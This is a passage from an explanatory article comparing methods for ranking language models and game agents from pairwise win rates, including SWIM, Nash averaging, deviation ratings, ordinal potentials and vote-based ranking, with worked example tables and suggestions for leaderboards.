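Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament called SWIM (Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking), which adds models one at a time. A new model first meets a random model already in the ranking. After each matchup, the method refits the Bradley-Terry scores and picks the closest-rated opponent that the new model hasn't met. The number of opponents grows with the logarithm of the pool size:

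| | Matchups to rank 20 models | Matchups to rank 100 models | Matchups to add one model to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 19 | 99 | 1 |
| SWIM | 65 | 567 | 7 |
| Round-robin | 190 | 4,950 | 100 |

Each matchup takes 3,220 calls, four for each of the 805 prompts. Ranking 20 models takes about 61,000 calls with a fixed baseline, 209,000 with SWIM and 612,000 with a round-robin. In repeated trials on random subsets of the 20 models, without length control, SWIM agreed with Arena almost as closely as the round-robin did, and both agreed with it more closely than AlpacaEval did.

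SWIM's scores again depend partly on the schedule, because the ratings help determine which models are compared. If additivity fails, the final scores can change with the order in which models join. Most of its matchups are also between close models, where a judge's verdicts are most often inconsistent with each other. The good results suggest that neither problem was serious for these 20 models, which fits the absence of majority cycles in their win rates.

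## How to rank players when no single order fits

A vector rating can predict all three matchups in rock-paper-scissors, but it doesn't determine who should rank first. Bradley-Terry always gives an order, but the order can depend on which players entered. Researchers have proposed several other rules for ranking players whose win-rate table contains cycles. Some allow ties, and the rules can produce different rankings even for five players.

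### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues treat the choice of a player as a game in its own right. Two managers each pick a player, or a set of probabilities for sending different players, and the payoff is the log-odds of winning. A mixture with probabilities p_j is an equilibrium if no player has an advantage against it on average:

score of i = Σ_j p_j L_ij ≤ 0 for every player i.

If several mixtures qualify, the method uses the most even one, as Nash clustering does. A player's Nash average is its score against that mixture. A mixture always scores zero against itself, and no player can score above zero against this one, so the players it includes all score exactly zero and tie for first place.

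Here is the 70% rock-paper-scissors game, with and without a duplicate scissors:

| Player | Probability without the copy | Probability with the copy | Nash average in both cases | Average log-odds with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | +0.21 |
| Paper | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | −0.21 |
| Scissors | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Second scissors | – | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a second copy of scissors makes rock first under the plain average, because rock now beats two players. Under Nash averaging, the two copies share the probability that the single scissors had. Rock still meets scissors a third of the time and paper a third of the time, so its score stays at zero. In any table, splitting a player's probability between identical copies leaves every opponent's score unchanged, so an equilibrium of the old table is still an equilibrium of the new one.

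Adding a copy of a player can change the scores when there is more than one equilibrium, although Balduzzi and colleagues state that copies never change the result. Suppose X and Y are evenly matched, X beats Z 60% of the time and Y beats Z 90% of the time. Any mixture of X and Y is an equilibrium, and the most even one is half and half, which gives Z a score of −1.30. Adding a copy of Y changes the most even mixture to a third each for X and the two Ys, which lowers Z's score to −1.60. Exact ties are rare in measured win rates, so this matters more for the theory than for a leaderboard.

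### What Nash averaging leaves out

The tie for first place is reasonable when each player in the cycle beats the next by the same margin, but less so when the margins differ. All three players get the same score even if A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A only 51% of the time.

Nash averaging ignores results against players outside the equilibrium. If one player usually beats everyone, the equilibrium is that player alone, and the rest are ranked by how they do against that player. This is equivalent to a leaderboard that uses the champion as a fixed baseline. In the earlier example, A beats both B and C 55% of the time, so B and C tie for second place even though B beats C 95% of the time.

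Small errors in the table can also change the scores a lot. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost exactly even. If C has a slight edge over A, the three form a cycle and all score zero. If A has the slight edge, A is first, C is just behind, and B falls to −1.5. B's place depends on a matchup B doesn't play in, and even thousands of games may not settle whether A or C is ahead. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria can jump in this way. They prove the weaker guarantee that no player has an advantage of more than ε over the computed mixture if every log-odds entry is accurate to within ε.

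Balduzzi and colleagues also applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, with one manager choosing agents and the other choosing games. A human player tied with the best programs. The researchers take this to mean that the benchmark has too many games that suit current programs. But the equilibrium favours games that are hard for the agents, so the result also reflects the method's adversarial choice of games. The researchers call Nash "a harsh master" and note that users can't choose the weights themselves, though they may have good reasons to prefer different ones.

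### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any number of players and any payoffs. With three or more players, a game can have many separate Nash equilibria that are hard to compute and give different ratings, so the paper uses coarse correlated equilibria instead. The definition involves an imaginary coordinator who draws a combination of choices from a known distribution σ and tells each player what to choose. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain, on average, by ignoring the coordinator and always making one fixed choice.

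The deviation rating of a choice a′ for player p is the gain from switching to it permanently:

r_p(a′) = Σ_a σ(a) [G_p(a′, a_−p) − G_p(a)],

where G_p is p's payoff, a is the combination that the coordinator draws, and a_−p is the other players' part of it. At an equilibrium, no gain is above zero. To choose among equilibria, the method:

1. finds the distribution that makes the largest gain as small as possible;
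2. fixes the gains that cannot go any lower;
3. repeats this for the remaining choices until every gain is fixed.

Each round is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly for small games.

A copied choice adds a constraint identical to an existing one and gives the coordinator more combinations to draw from, but these have the same payoffs as existing ones. The possible sets of gains therefore stay the same, and so do the ratings. This holds even with several equilibria, because the method selects the gains directly, regardless of which distribution produces them. In the example with X, Y and Z, Z gets −2.20 with or without the copy of Y. For an ordinary win-rate table with a single equilibrium, deviation ratings equal Nash averages.

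Adding a mixture of existing choices doesn't change the other ratings either. Marris and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they make the same choice. They filled the game with players who mix the three moves in different proportions. When most of these players chose paper most of the time, scissors had the highest average payoff, but the deviation ratings stayed equal.

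### Four language models tied for first

Marris and colleagues argue that comparing language models is naturally a three-player game, in which two players choose models and a third chooses the prompt. Analyzing the game requires results for every model on every prompt, but Arena collects answers from only two models per prompt. Marris and colleagues therefore used LiveBench, a benchmark that scored every model on each of 18 tasks. Each model player's payoff is its model's lead over the other model on the chosen task. The task player's payoff is the size of the gap, so it gains more from tasks that separate the models and nothing from tasks that every model fails.

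On data from August 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first. Each was strong on a different task, with Claude standing out in generating code, for example, and Gemini in summarising. Elo and plain averages gave almost identical ratings, and neither produced this tie. In the ranking that did, being the best at ten identical tasks counts for no more than being the best at one. That protects the ranking from a benchmark padded with similar tasks, but it's a drawback if users need one kind of task ten times as often.

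Marris and colleagues point out that there is no general measure of how good a rating is, so they argue for deviation ratings mostly by proving properties of the method. They also ran one practical test, in which they repeatedly rated a small population of random strategies and replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker, both average payoffs and deviation ratings moved the population closer to equilibrium. In Sheriff, a bargaining game that isn't zero-sum, only deviation ratings did. Two small games are limited evidence, but the test measures something other than the properties built into the method.

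### Ordinal potential ratings

A table with no cycles has a correct order, yet Elo can still get it wrong. Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, give an example with four players:

| | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 94% | 60% | 73% |
| Player 2 | – | 53% | 53% |
| Player 3 | – | – | 81% |

Each player usually beats everyone below it, but Elo rates player 3 about 106 points above player 2. The largest disc in the disc decomposition also wrongly ranks player 3 above player 2.

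Their remedy is to shrink the differences between large and small wins before fitting Elo. They convert each win rate p to a margin m = 2p − 1, then replace m with tanh(βm)/β. With β = 7, a 94% win rate counts about 2.5 times as much as a 53% one, instead of about 15 times as much. Elo then puts player 2 just ahead of player 3. Vadori and Savani prove that a large enough β recovers the order of any table that has no cycles and no ties. As β grows, every majority counts about the same, so the fit approaches a count of how many opponents each player usually beats, which gives the right order for a complete table without cycles.

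For tables with cycles, "Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating" trains a neural network that gives each player a score, called an ordinal potential, and uses components called discs to represent the cycles. The player who usually loses a matchup must never have the higher score. Players in a cycle can satisfy this rule only if they all have the same score. Among 20 AlphaStar agents, the network gave the top seven their own ratings, followed by twelve tied in one large cycle and one that lost to all the others.

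Such ties can include every player. Suppose 100 players have a clear order, except that the last beats the first 51% of the time. One cycle then runs through all 100, so they all get the same rating. Cycles like this seem to be common in practice. When Vadori and Savani drew 81 random subsets from nine games, 67 had a cycle through every player. They didn't learn a ranking for those subsets, because every score would have been zero.

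In those subsets, the method is mainly useful for describing who beats whom. It identified the favourite in 97% of matchups in a small version of Go, compared with 93% for multidimensional Elo and 84% for Elo. These figures include the 90% of entries used for training, so they mostly measure fit. The method also depends heavily on close matchups. In the four-player example, player 2's place depends on two win rates of 53%, and an 80% chance of distinguishing a 53% win rate from an even one requires about 2,200 games.

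### Ranking by votes

Voting theory offers a way to break a cycle instead of declaring a tie. The Kemeny-Young method treats each comparison as a vote and picks the order that contradicts the fewest votes. Finding that order becomes impractical for large pools, so Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, approximate it with scores. A vote for i over j costs

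1 / (1 + e^((s_i − s_j)/τ)),

where τ sets how sharply the cost changes. The cost is nearly 0 if i's score is much higher than j's and nearly 1 if it is much lower. The method looks for the scores with the lowest total cost, within a fixed range.

The formula resembles Elo's but gives upsets less weight. If a player beats an opponent whose score is five units higher (with τ = 1), the log loss is 5.0, while this formula's loss is 0.99. One very surprising result therefore can't outweigh several ordinary ones.

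This makes it possible to guarantee that a Condorcet winner comes first. Let c be that player, σ the logistic curve, and N_cj the number of votes for c over j. The total cost of the votes between them is

N_cj − (N_cj − N_jc) σ(s_c − s_j).

Because c beats every opponent, the term in brackets is always positive, and raising c's score always lowers the quantity being minimized. The best solution therefore gives c the highest allowed score. Elo may not rank c first, because with an even schedule it ranks players by average win rate.

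The loss function isn't convex, so gradient descent can miss the best solution. Lanctot and colleagues tested the method on 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public archive of elections, sports results and other preferences. When a set had a Condorcet winner, the method ranked that candidate first 92% to 100% of the time in the size groups with up to 500 candidates, but 56% of the time in the group with more than 500.

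The paper names Chatbot Arena as an example of the evaluations its method is meant for, but its experiments don't use Chatbot Arena votes. The closest experiment simulates 20 agents in four-player contests. When at least 59% of the pairs had never met, the method came closest to the true order, whether opponents were random or of similar skill, though Elo did about as well with random opponents. Each simulated agent had a single true skill, so the experiment tests how the method handles missing data but not cycles.

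The largest test of the method used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, by 52,958 players. Each game's order of finish gives 21 pairs of players to predict. On held-out games, the method got 8.10 pairs wrong on average, compared with 8.34 for Elo and 10.5 for guessing. A bowl-shaped variant, which doesn't guarantee first place to a Condorcet winner, got 8.05 wrong. The figures for the three trained methods are their lowest errors during training, before they began to overfit. Because the stopping point was chosen using the test games, these errors are slightly too low.

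### Five players, four rankings

The differences are easiest to see on a single invented table. A, B and C form a cycle, all three beat D and E, and D beats E:

| | against B | against C | against D | against E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 45% | 60% | 60% |
| B | – | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| C | – | – | 70% | 60% |
| D | – | – | – | 60% |

The next table shows each method's ranking when all pairs play equally often, and how that ranking changes if a copy of A joins or if A and C never play each other. An equals sign marks a tie.

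| Method | Full table | With a copy of A | A and C never meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | B, A, C, E, D | A, C, B, E, D | A, B, C, E, D |
| Nash averaging and deviation ratings | A = B = C, E, D | No change | Depends on how the gap is filled |
| Ordinal potential | A = B = C, D, E | No change | A, B, C, D, E |
| Fewest contradicted votes | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C or C, A, B at the top | A, B, C, D, E |

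Elo puts B first because of its 90% win rate against D, even though A beats B 70% of the time. Adding a copy of A gives B another opponent that it usually loses to, so B falls to third place.

Nash averaging gives no weight to B's large win over D, because D is outside the equilibrium. It also ranks E above D, even though D usually beats E, because E does better against the equilibrium mixture of A, B and C. The ordinal potential correctly ranks D above E but doesn't use the size of any win.

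The voting rule breaks the cycle at its weakest point, C's 55% win rate over A. Of the four methods, only this one ranks A strictly ahead of B and B strictly ahead of C on the full table. However, adding copies of A can change the ranking. With one copy, that order contradicts two 55% majorities, which the rule penalizes as much as contradicting B's 60% majority over C. With two copies, C takes first place.

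Missing pairs cause the most trouble for Nash averaging and deviation ratings, which need a complete table. If A and C have never met, filling the gap with 50% makes them tie for first under both methods. Nash averaging uses an even mixture of A and C, which puts B third, but deviation ratings correspond to a mixture with about 74% A, which puts E third and leaves B and D tied for last. Filling the gap by additivity instead makes A the favourite against everyone. The ranking then depends only on results against A, so D and E tie for second, ahead of B and C, even though B and C both usually beat D and E. The other methods can leave the pair out, but the cycle then disappears from the data, and the ordinal potential gives a strict order that the full table would not support.

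### What a leaderboard could publish

Which rule to use depends on what the ranking is for. Someone who wants the model most likely to beat a typical entrant may prefer average win rates, and someone who fears being exploited by a particular opponent may prefer Nash averaging. A leaderboard can let readers choose by publishing the win-rate table beside its scores, since even 50 models make only 1,225 pairs. Each entry should include the number of votes and list ties separately, because the treatment of ties affected the tests of Arena votes. Pairs that have never met should be left blank so that nobody mistakes a predicted win rate for an observed one.

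The cyclic share would show how much of that table the scores fail to reproduce, but only if readers could compare it with the share that noise alone would produce, as in Xing's test of Arena votes. The leaderboard should also list which pairs it included and how it weighted them. The cyclic share still doesn't show which matchups the scores fit poorly. In the five-player table, the share is 46%, and about two-fifths of that comes from B's matchup with D, which isn't part of the cycle.

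When two models are close in the ranking, the leaderboard could show their direct win rate, with a confidence interval, next to the win rate their scores imply. With 200 decisive votes, about the average per pair in Xing's data, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. That is too wide to confirm a gap like the 26 rating points between the top two models in LMArena's example, which implies a 54% win rate. A site would need about 1,200 direct votes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from 50%, so it could send more of its votes to neighbouring models near the top. It should then weight the pairs evenly when it fits the scores, because the extra matchups would otherwise change the ranking.
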